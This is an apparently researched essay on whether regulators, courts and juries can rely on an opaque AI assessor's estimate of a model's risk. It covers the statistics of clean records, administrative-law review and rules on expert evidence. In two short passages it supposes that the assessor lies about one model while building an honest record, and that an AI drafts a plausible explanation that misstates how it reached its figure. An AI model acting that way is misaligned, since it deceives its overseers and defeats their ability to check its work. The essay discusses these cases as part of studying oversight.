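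A checker is useful only if people know exactly what it has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of the 290 results with code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement sixteen months earlier, so nobody had adapted it to fit the proof.

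A developer might prove that a piece of software never sends data to an outside address, but nobody can state "this model is safe" with the same precision. The developer could not prove that a model will cause no serious incident next year, because that depends on what users attempt and what attackers discover. Any such proof would rest on assumptions about users and attackers, which the board would have to judge. An assessor could still state parts of a safety case as claims that can be proved, and the board would then have less to take on trust.

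### Medicines nobody fully understands

Most safety evidence is more like the evidence for a medicine. Paracetamol relieves pain, and people have trusted it for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this example in *Justifiability and AI* to argue that trust does not require understanding. People trust a drug because it has been through large trials and because they believe the agency that approved it wants to protect patients.

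In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medical AI. Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, and their knowledge of causes is incomplete. He argued that in such a field, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. On this view, a hospital can reasonably choose a diagnostic system that nobody can explain over a less accurate one that doctors understand.

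A trial can establish that a drug works without revealing how. Researchers choose at random which patients receive the drug, then compare them with the rest. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between them is probably due to the drug. Such a trial requires many similar patients, a comparison group, and an outcome that happens often enough to measure.

London's argument supports trusting the AI assessor only to the extent that someone has verified its accuracy. The evidence for the assessor's 1 in 1,000 estimate is much weaker than the evidence from a drug trial. The systems it cleared differ from one another far more than doses of a drug do. The board also has no comparison group of similar systems that developers released without clearance, and the outcome is so rare that 300 cases may include none.

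Drug regulators face the last problem too, because trials can miss rare side effects, and they respond by monitoring drugs after approval. Medical AI often lacks this safeguard. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9.0% of the devices' documents included a prospective study of performance after release. A regulator can withdraw a drug after it harms a few patients, but monitoring that detects only serious incidents comes too late if the first one costs $200 billion.

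### What 300 clean records support

The assessor's record is still evidence, and the board can calculate how much it supports. Suppose that each of the 300 systems had the same chance, p, of a serious incident in its first year, and that incidents were independent. The chance of no incidents is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.99%. If the risk were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of cases and gives almost the same answer, 3/300 or 1%.

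The assessor's estimate is ten times lower than that bound. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 comparable systems without an incident. If the assessor cleared 300 more each year, this would take at least nine more years, and by then both the assessor and the systems would probably have changed a great deal.

| True first-year risk of each system | Chance that 300 systems have no incident |
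|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% |
| 1 in 300 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |

A clean record would therefore be unsurprising whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500. A board that began by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely would now put the new model's risk at 1 in 302, which implies an expected loss of about $660 million. At the upper bound of 1%, the expected loss is $2 billion, ten times what the assessor's figure implies. The board can reasonably use the record to argue that the risk is probably below 1%, but it would have to rely on the analysis that nobody can follow to argue that the risk is as low as 1 in 1,000.

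Even the 1% bound assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Developers often release a model because it can do things that earlier systems could not, and those new abilities may make it dangerous. The assessor's skill may not carry over to the new model either. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities. If the 300 systems were mostly translation tools and customer service chatbots, their record would provide almost no evidence about a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

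The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently. Suppose developers built all 300 from ten underlying models, so that a flaw in one would affect every system built from it. In the extreme case the board would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be 26%. Using several assessors would not solve this problem if they all overlooked the same flaw.

If the assessor had a reason to mislead people, the record could be worthless. An assessor that wanted one model released could judge 300 others honestly and lie about that one. A longer clean record would not rule this out, because such an assessor would produce one too.

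Finally, the count of zero depends on how "serious incident" is defined. California's definition, for example, excluded the break-in at Hugging Face. A board that hears of 300 systems without a serious incident should ask who chose the definition and which events it narrowly excluded.

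## What have courts asked of agencies whose science judges cannot follow?

If a regulator approved the new model and someone challenged the permit, the regulator would have to defend its decision in court. American judges, few of whom have any scientific training, have reviewed agencies' decisions about nuclear waste, leaded petrol and car safety for half a century. They decide whether the agency reasoned acceptably, not whether it was right. They can usually do this because somebody at the agency understood the science and could explain it.

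### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court gave the leading account of what those words mean in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety.

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Its road safety agency estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency decided that the rule might now achieve very little, and withdrew it. The Supreme Court ruled against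 the agency, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags, an omission that judges could recognize without engineering expertise. According to Pierce (2026), the agency had also relied on a finding that was inconsistent with the evidence.

The justices said that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision normally fails if the agency:

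- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Otherwise, judges must not replace the agency's judgement with their own. They can accept an unclear explanation if they can work out how the agency reasoned.

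### Should judges study the science?

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), seven years before *State Farm*, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington argued over how closely they should examine scientific evidence. Makers of lead additives had challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order to reduce the lead in petrol. The record was more than 10,000 pages long, and no single study in it settled whether lead from exhausts endangered health.

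The court upheld the order 5–4 because many inconclusive studies together gave it a rational basis. Some of the studies supported one another in ways a judge could see. EPA had calculated that a typical man in a city with a certain level of lead in the air would get 29% of his lead by breathing. An experiment that tracked the lead in a volunteer's body put the figure at 28%.

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the order, but he thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate" judges to weigh such evidence. He wanted courts to insist on good procedures instead, so that scientists and the public could find an agency's mistakes. In *Coping With Technology Through the Legal Process* (1977), he asked agencies to disclose where experts disagreed, where information was limited, and which parts of a decision were value judgements. He praised a transportation secretary who had held public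 hearings before letting Concorde land in the United States. The secretary had written that a decision that "cannot be explained" was very likely arbitrary.

Judge Harold Leventhal also voted to uphold the order, but he thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had been rational. Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He thought no review would be better than a "charade" in which courts approved decisions without understanding them.

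Neither judge's method would work on the AI assessor's analysis, because judges and outside scientists could not follow it. Bazelon's method would still help with the evidence around it, such as the list of 300 systems.

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot impose procedures on agencies beyond those in the statutes. So a court could not order a regulator to test the assessor in public unless a statute or the regulator's own rules required it. Leventhal's approach, now called "hard look" review, has lasted better. In *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, Hammond (2024) defends it partly because judges who have worked through a technical record can explain that record to Congress and the public in ordinary language. She cites a study of decades of litigation over air quality standards, which concluded that judges' scrutiny could make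 EPA's scientific work more rigorous.

### The frontiers of science

The dispute behind *Vermont Yankee* returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain but thought it probable. An appeals court struck down the rule because it kept the uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It said that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

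A regulator defending the new model's permit would certainly quote that passage, but the rest of the opinion would help the regulator less. The justices also relied on the assumption's limited purpose, since the Commission was not using it to choose a storage site or method. And the zero was one figure in a table that deliberately overstated other releases, so an error in the zero might not matter much. The assessor's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be the most important number in the permit, and nothing would offset an error in it.

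The Commission could also explain its prediction. It described how water might reach the waste after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, and referred readers to public staff reports that modelled the flow of contaminated water. The Supreme Court found that the Commission had "digested this mass of material". A regulator could list ways the new model might cause a serious incident, but it could not say how the assessor had weighed them.

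Lawyers disagree about how much the "frontiers of science" passage matters. Elliott (2021) calls it incoherent, since the frontier is only a metaphor and the justices have never explained the exceptions. He thinks they probably meant to rebuke Bazelon, not to create a new kind of deference. Hammond found that lower courts usually quote the passage and then work through the challengers' objections anyway. But in 2023 a federal court gave "extreme deference" to the Army Corps of Engineers' choice of models, without showing how the Corps had answered each of EPA's concerns about them.

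Courts are often lenient about agencies' scientific models. *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025) quotes a ruling that judges should reject such a model only when it "bears no rational relationship" to the data. That ruling might be the regulator's best precedent, because challengers normally have to show that an agency acted arbitrarily. They would struggle to show that the assessor's analysis was unrelated to the data if they could not tell how it used the data. But the regulator could not show that the analysis was related to the data either, and *State Farm* requires the agency to explain its decision.

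### Facts and the meaning of statutes

Judges also used to defer to agencies about the law. Under a 1984 ruling called *Chevron*, they accepted any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute from the agency in charge of it. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended this practice on 28 June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer on facts. A commentary on the legal site JD Supra quotes the justices' statement that the Administrative Procedure Act requires review of "policymaking and factfinding" to be deferential.

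If a statute required a permit for every "new" model, a court would decide for itself whether a retrained model was new, but it would defer to the regulator on how likely the model was to cause harm.

The day before *Loper Bright*, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court put an EPA plan to reduce smog on hold. Justice Gorsuch's opinion repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, when it meant nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Court soon corrected the text. JD Supra describes a news article that used the error to question whether judges could handle the science they might now face, a worry Bazelon would have recognised. The majority's objection, which did not depend on the chemistry, was that EPA had not adequately explained whether its plan would still make sense if many of the states it covered dropped out. Judges can notice such an omission without understanding the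 science, just as they had noticed the omission of airbags.

By Hammond's count, the Supreme Court had not used *Baltimore Gas* to justify extra deference since 1989, but it did so again in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the opinion reserves the highest deference for an agency's "predictive or scientific judgments" about a project's effects. A regulator's estimate of a model's risk would fit that description well if the estimate were really the regulator's own.

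It is less clear what happens when an agency presents a legal question as a technical one. *SCOTUS's GVR in American Gas* (2026), by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group critical of deference to agencies, calls *Seven County* "difficult to square" with *Loper Bright* in some cases of this kind. In one of them, an appeals court deferred to the Department of Energy on whether a furnace's ability to use existing vents was a "performance characteristic" under a statute. A dissenting judge called this "Loper Bright avoidance". After the government declined to defend the ruling, the Supreme Court told the appeals court in June 2026 to reconsider, but did not indicate which arguments it accepted.

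### What the agency must do for itself

Judges defer to agencies because they presume that agencies have expertise. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program suggests that judges check this by asking whether the agency still employs relevant experts, whether those experts worked on the decision, and whether outsiders can trace the reasoning. These questions had practical importance in 2025, when EPA was losing almost 23% of its staff. Older cases had already established that an agency must do some of the work itself.

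In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had capped their fees after only talking to his staff, without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The statute required a "full hearing", and the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider and appraise it himself. In a second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court voided his order because he had not allowed the agents a full hearing.

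Like the Secretary's assistants, an AI assessor sifts evidence for a busy official, but the regulator could not check its work as the Secretary could have checked theirs. The rule might not apply to AI permits, because it came from a statute that required a hearing, and a law on AI permits might not require one. It is also hard to enforce, because in 1941, in another round of the same dispute, the Supreme Court said that judges should not probe how the Secretary had reached his decision.

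Judges also may not uphold a decision for reasons that the agency itself did not give, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that the Supreme Court followed in *State Farm*. If the regulator had issued the permit without a proper explanation, the developer's lawyers could not save it by offering a better one in court. The regulator would have to decide again and adopt the new explanation as its own.

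Agencies can use outside help if they keep control of the decision. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to help calculate what phone companies must pay into a universal service fund. Opponents argued that this gave government power to a private body. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge six to three because the Commission kept all the decision-making authority and took only non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). According to the case archive Oyez, the company produces the first projections, and the Commission reviews them, revises them if needed, and approves them. Officials can revise a revenue projection because they can see what is wrong with it. A regulator could reject the assessor's 1 in 1,000 or replace it with a more cautious number, but could not tell from the analysis which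 number was better.

Lower courts have overturned decisions in which the agency did too little of its own analysis. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program quotes a 2001 ruling that an agency "abdicates its role" if it gives "near-total deference to private parties' estimates". Hammond mentions a 2017 case in which the Bureau of Land Management had relied on other federal agencies for its economic analysis. The court declined to give it extra deference because the expertise was not its own. Since an agency can lose that deference by relying on other agencies' expertise, it would probably also lose it by relying on an assessor that nobody understands.

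### The case for using algorithms

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reached a more favourable conclusion in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argued that agencies could use machine learning, even to make some decisions automatically, without major changes to American administrative law.

They argued that courts worry about delegating public power to private parties because those parties may serve themselves, but an algorithm has no business interests of its own. People also have to state mathematically what they want it to achieve, which is more precise than most instructions Congress gives agencies. They thought an agency could give sufficient reasons by explaining the algorithm's goal, design and data, and showing through testing that it worked. Judges already accept complicated models on similar grounds, so an agency would not have to explain how the algorithm combined its inputs to reach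 each result.

This works well when testing is easy. An agency that uses an algorithm to choose which restaurants to inspect for hygiene can also inspect some at random, and see within months whether the restaurants the algorithm chose have more violations. Nobody could test the assessor's estimate that quickly. Coglianese and Lehr's point about self-interest is also weaker if the assessor might be misaligned.

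### Models that nobody could examine

Courts have already dealt with officials who relied on models that the people affected could not examine. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district rated teachers with a private company's software and used the scores in decisions to dismiss them. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own scores, and the district did not check them either. A federal judge let the teachers take their claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure the scores were correct. He did not think the company had to reveal its method, but the district would have to stop using it for such decisions if its secrecy made fair procedure impossible. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

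In the same case, the teachers lost a different argument, that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. The judge held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He was much stricter about whether teachers could contest a score than about whether the method worked well.

Dutch officials issued permits for farms and other projects partly on the basis of AERIUS, a government program that calculated how much nitrogen each project would deposit on protected nature reserves. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such a program could be a "black box" to the people affected. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that opponents could challenge them and judges could review them.

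In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined government data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model, even to the judges, partly because people might learn to evade it. The court therefore could not verify what the system did. It ruled that the law behind SyRI lacked sufficient safeguards and violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

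The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs. The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could at least check the answers and public records that went into his score. But it required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and doubts over accuracy. Judges could not let the score decide whether someone went to prison or for how long, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence.

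In all four cases, some human understood the model or could have understood it, and the Dutch government could comply with the AERIUS ruling by publishing what its experts already knew. Publication would not work as a remedy for the assessor's analysis, but the Houston and Wisconsin rules could still apply. Under the Houston rule, officials could not use an unverifiable estimate for decisions whose grounds someone has a right to contest. The Wisconsin rule would let a regulator consider the assessor's estimate as long as other reasons were enough to justify the permit.

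### Would the permit survive?

Suppose Congress had created the regulator in the invented case, and people exposed to the risk sued to overturn the permit. If the regulator had written only that the assessor put the risk at 1 in 1,000, it would probably lose, because it would have repeated someone else's conclusion without connecting it to any facts. *Baltimore Gas* would not help the regulator much, since the Commission in that case had made its own prediction and explained it.

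A more careful regulator might win. It could point to the 300 systems without a serious incident, explain why the new model resembled them, and conclude that the risk was probably below 1%. It could then argue that the model's benefits justified an expected loss of up to $2 billion, and mention the assessor's lower figure only as further support. It should also discuss the $180 billion of damage that the developer could not pay for, since a court might consider that an important aspect of the problem. A judge could follow every step of this argument, and could uphold the permit without agreeing with it.

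That argument would work only if the statute allowed a 1% chance of a $200 billion loss. If the regulator had to find that the risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000, the permit would depend on the opaque analysis. The regulator could give reasons for trusting the assessor, but not its own reasons for the estimate. American courts have not settled whether such reasons can satisfy *State Farm*. Coglianese and Lehr's argument suggests that they could if the testing were strong enough. The assessor's record is not strong enough to support an estimate that low, so the permit would probably fail.

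The statute would also affect who benefits from doubt. In *Ethyl*, EPA could act on suggestive evidence because the law directed it to prevent danger before anyone had proved harm. Hammond contrasts this with a 2023 case about lobster fishing and endangered whales, in which an appeals court ruled that officials could not fill gaps in the data with assumptions that favoured the whales. A law that presumed models unsafe until someone proved them safe would make an opaque estimate much less useful to the developer.

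The regulator could also win without deserving to. An AI system could draft a fluent technical explanation of the 1 in 1,000 figure that plausibly linked the facts to the decision, even if the assessor had reached the figure another way. If officials signed it without realising this, the record would appear to satisfy *State Farm*. Judges would rarely question the officials about what they had understood, and could end up conducting the "charade" that Leventhal warned about.

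## How do trials handle scientific evidence beyond the judge and jury?

A court reviewing a permit decides whether the regulator reasoned acceptably. If the new model caused an incident and people sued for their losses, a trial court would have to establish the facts, including how dangerous the model was and what the developer could have known. The fact-finder, who does this, is the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge. Fact-finders rely on expert witnesses for subjects they have never studied. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* calls this a paradox because the people evaluating the testimony know less about the subject than the witness does. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a famous judge, asked how jurors could choose between two experts when they needed experts because they were "incompetent for such a task".

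### Education or deference

In 1993 the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller distinguished two ways an expert can help a judge or jury. She can educate them so that they can reason about the evidence and reach their own conclusion. For example, an engineer might explain how cracks grow in metal so that jurors can judge for themselves whether a photograph shows one. Alternatively, she can state her conclusion and invite them to defer to it. Allen and Miller preferred education, because a verdict is supposed to be the judge's or jury's own rational judgement.

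A statistician could explain to a jury in a few minutes why 300 systems without a serious incident suggest a risk below 1%. But jurors could only defer to the AI assessor's estimate of 1 in 1,000 or ignore it, because nobody could teach them the analysis behind it.

### From Frye to Rule 702

American judges decide which experts a jury may hear. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted to use a lie detection test based on changes in blood pressure. The court refused to allow it because a technique had to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. Under this rule, a judge only had to find out what specialists thought of the science, not evaluate it.

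The Supreme Court replaced the rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two boys born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and lower courts had excluded their experts for lack of general acceptance. The justices said judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. They suggested asking whether a theory is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, what the method's error rate is, and whether other scientists accept it. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges excluded the experts again, though Judge Alex Kozinski complained that he and his colleagues were "no match for any of the witnesses".

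In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who smoked claimed that industrial chemicals had contributed to his lung cancer. The Supreme Court said a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. This is a serious problem for the assessor's estimate, because no human can show how the data lead to it. In 1999, the Court extended *Daubert* to engineers and other technical experts.

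Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment added the words "more likely than not" in December 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. The amendment made it clearer that the judge must first decide whether the evidence meets the requirements.

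### Brewer's argument

*Daubert* assumes that judges can tell good science from bad. In 1998 the legal philosopher Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, argued that most cannot. He imagined mathematicians disagreeing over whether Andrew Wiles had really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and someone asking twelve people who were not mathematicians to settle it. He thought American trials were disturbingly close to this. His argument runs as follows:

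1. Each side calls qualified scientists, who contradict one another, and their testimony does not show a layperson who is right.
2. To choose between them for good reasons, a person must understand the aims and methods of science.
3. Most judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour.
4. A choice made in this way is "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the person has no good reason to think it leads to the truth.
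5. A verdict that depends heavily on such a choice is often arbitrary too, and the law's own standards do not justify it.

Brewer concludes that these verdicts violate a norm he calls "intellectual due process". Legal systems already promise not to decide people's cases arbitrarily, and he thinks this promise covers a court's reasoning about facts as well as its procedures.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Jurors who always believed the better-qualified scientist might be right more often than chance. But lawyers with enough money can usually find a distinguished witness for either side, and then credentials do not help jurors choose between them. Track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, are seldom available in court. For example, a toxicologist who testifies about the cause of one man's cancer will probably never find out whether she was right.

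Brewer's problem gets worse if the evidence is opaque. Suppose the people suing the developer had their own AI assessor, which estimated the model's risk at 1 in 20. A jury choosing between the two assessors would be in the position Brewer describes, and so would a panel of Nobel laureates, because understanding the aims and methods of science would not enable anyone to tell which analysis was better.

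### Teaching judges science, or asking scientists

In *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* (2000), Beecher-Monas replied that judges can learn to assess scientific validity. She agreed that many were doing it badly, admitting baseless evidence and excluding evidence that scientists found uncontroversial. But scientists often criticise work outside their own fields, because all sciences share certain ways of reasoning about probability and analogy, and she thought people without scientific training could learn these too. Judges have to decide whether studies, which all have flaws, support what an expert says, but they do not have to design perfect experiments themselves.

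She proposed that a judge examine how well the theory explains the facts, look at all the available data, check the assumptions that fill the gaps, examine the methods, and then assess how probable the conclusion is. She based this partly on how the Environmental Protection Agency assesses whether chemicals cause cancer. With the AI assessor, a judge could look at the data on the 300 systems and question the assumption that the new model resembles them, but could not examine the theory or the method.

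Edward Cheng drew the opposite lesson in *The Consensus Rule* (2022), arguing that courts should stop asking laypeople scientific questions. Under his rule, a jury would decide whether the relevant experts accept that a chemical causes cancer, not whether it does. This goes further than *Frye*, which controlled what jurors could hear but left them to answer the scientific question. Cheng's proposal avoids much of Brewer's argument, because jurors can find out what most scientists believe without understanding the science.

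Cheng's approach does require someone to choose the right experts. Forensic dentists long accepted that they could match bite marks to a suspect's teeth, while scientists outside the field found little evidence for this. Experts may also have no consensus on a new question. Human experts could not accept or reject the assessor's analysis, though they might agree on how reliable the assessor had been. A court could use that agreement, but only to draw conclusions that the assessor's record supports.

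Dillon (2018) proposes in *Expertise on Trial* that the federal courts employ scientists with authority to decide scientific questions before trial, and have them testify at the trial. He argues that no judge can master every science, but that an institution can come much closer. The proposal would help with evidence too specialised for any one judge, but not with evidence that no scientist the court could hire would understand.

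### What judges and jurors understand

Research on judges partly supports Brewer. For a 2001 article, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues asked 400 state trial judges from all 50 states to explain how they would apply the *Daubert* criteria. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability (whether a test could prove a theory wrong) and 4% clearly understood error rates, compared with 71% for peer review and 82% for general acceptance. A judge can apply the last two criteria by asking what scientists think, as Cheng recommends.

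The survey measured what judges knew a few years after *Daubert* and did not test what they could learn. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a psychologist's study. In some versions, the study had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not significantly affect whether the judges would admit the study. But judges with scientific training rated the sound version more highly than other judges did, which is modest evidence for Beecher-Monas's view.

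Researchers usually study jurors with mock trials, because courts rarely allow anyone to observe real deliberations. Joel Cooper and colleagues (1996) showed people a filmed trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a man ill. The researchers varied his expert witness's credentials and the difficulty of her language. Better credentials made her more persuasive, but only when her testimony was hard to understand. This is the behaviour Brewer describes, although the mock jurors did pay attention to her testimony when they could follow it.

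Jurors can also focus on an impressive number and neglect a more important one. In a 1995 study by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues, mock jurors heard that a defendant's DNA matched a sample from a crime. Some heard only that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in a billion. Others also heard that laboratories reported false matches 2 times in 100. The second group convicted about as often as the first, though they should have been much more cautious, because a false match was 20 million times more likely to come from a laboratory error than from a coincidence.

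A jury could make the same mistake with the assessor's estimate. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assessor has made a serious error and that the true risk is 1 in 10. The overall risk is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.003

or about 3 in 1,000, three times the assessor's figure. Two-thirds of it comes from the chance that the assessor is wrong, which the figure of 1 in 1,000 does not include.

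Valerie Hans and colleagues (2011) studied whether deliberation and aids such as note-taking help jurors understand scientific evidence. They recruited 480 people from a Delaware jury pool, divided them into 60 juries, and showed them a robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA from hairs. People with more education and more science courses understood the testimony better. Some juries could take notes, ask questions or use a checklist, which helped only modestly.

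The Constitution guarantees juries in many civil cases, but American courts have disagreed about whether there is an exception for cases too complicated for any jury. In 1979 a federal appeals court in California refused to make one. The next year another, in Philadelphia, allowed an exception in a huge antitrust case about Japanese televisions, because it thought a verdict from jurors who could not understand the evidence might deny the parties due process. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

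Replacing the jury with a judge would not necessarily help. In a study of more than 3,500 criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel (1966) found that judges agreed with their juries in 78% of cases and disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. Jurors may therefore understand difficult evidence about as well as judges do, but both could be making the same mistakes.

### The Post Office and its computer

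In each of these trials, a human expert could at least explain the evidence. But English courts have also convicted hundreds of people on the output of a computer system they wrongly presumed was working.

Until 2000, an English prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts went back to an older presumption that machines work, so the defence had to find evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the computer had been working.

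The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office accused the people who ran its branches of taking the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. Defendants needed records of the software's faults to challenge it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held those records and often did not disclose them. Some defendants pleaded guilty because they could not explain the shortfalls.

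A civil judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss unless the defendant could disprove it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 but did not abolish the presumption. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it.

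In 2020, Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed to the ministry that a party relying on a computer should first disclose the computer's known bugs, error logs and audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. This would have helped the branch managers a great deal, because Fujitsu's engineers understood many of Horizon's faults but the evidence of them was withheld. A similar rule would give people suing over the new model any records of the assessor's past mistakes, but it would not let them find a mistake in an analysis that nobody could follow.

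### Proposed Rule 707

American rules on expert evidence have a gap for machine output. Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply to a police officer who ran a face-recognition program and reads out the result without knowing how the program works. The Advisory Committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a human giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. The published version exempted simple scientific instruments.

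Of the 59 comments the committee received, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because it thought it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Defence lawyers feared the opposite. NACDL's *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objected that prosecutors trying to save money would have a reason to drop their experts and rely on the machine's output alone. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually sides with business, also thought the rule would encourage unreliable evidence.

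Others objected to borrowing Rule 702's vocabulary because it describes human witnesses. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department wanted no rule and said parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence.

The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version has five parts:

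- (a) The party offering the evidence must show that it meets the same four requirements as expert testimony.
- (b) This "ordinarily" takes an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof.
- (c) The party must give its opponent reasonable notice.
- (d) The rule does not cover facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.
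- (e) Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

On 7 May the committee decided not to publish this version for comment until it had consulted technical experts and trial lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdening lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI. Ontario is moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have a text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules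 on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

According to the explanatory note to the revised draft, judges should usually find that an AI system has not met the reliability requirement if nobody can explain its results. But a party could still meet the requirement by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

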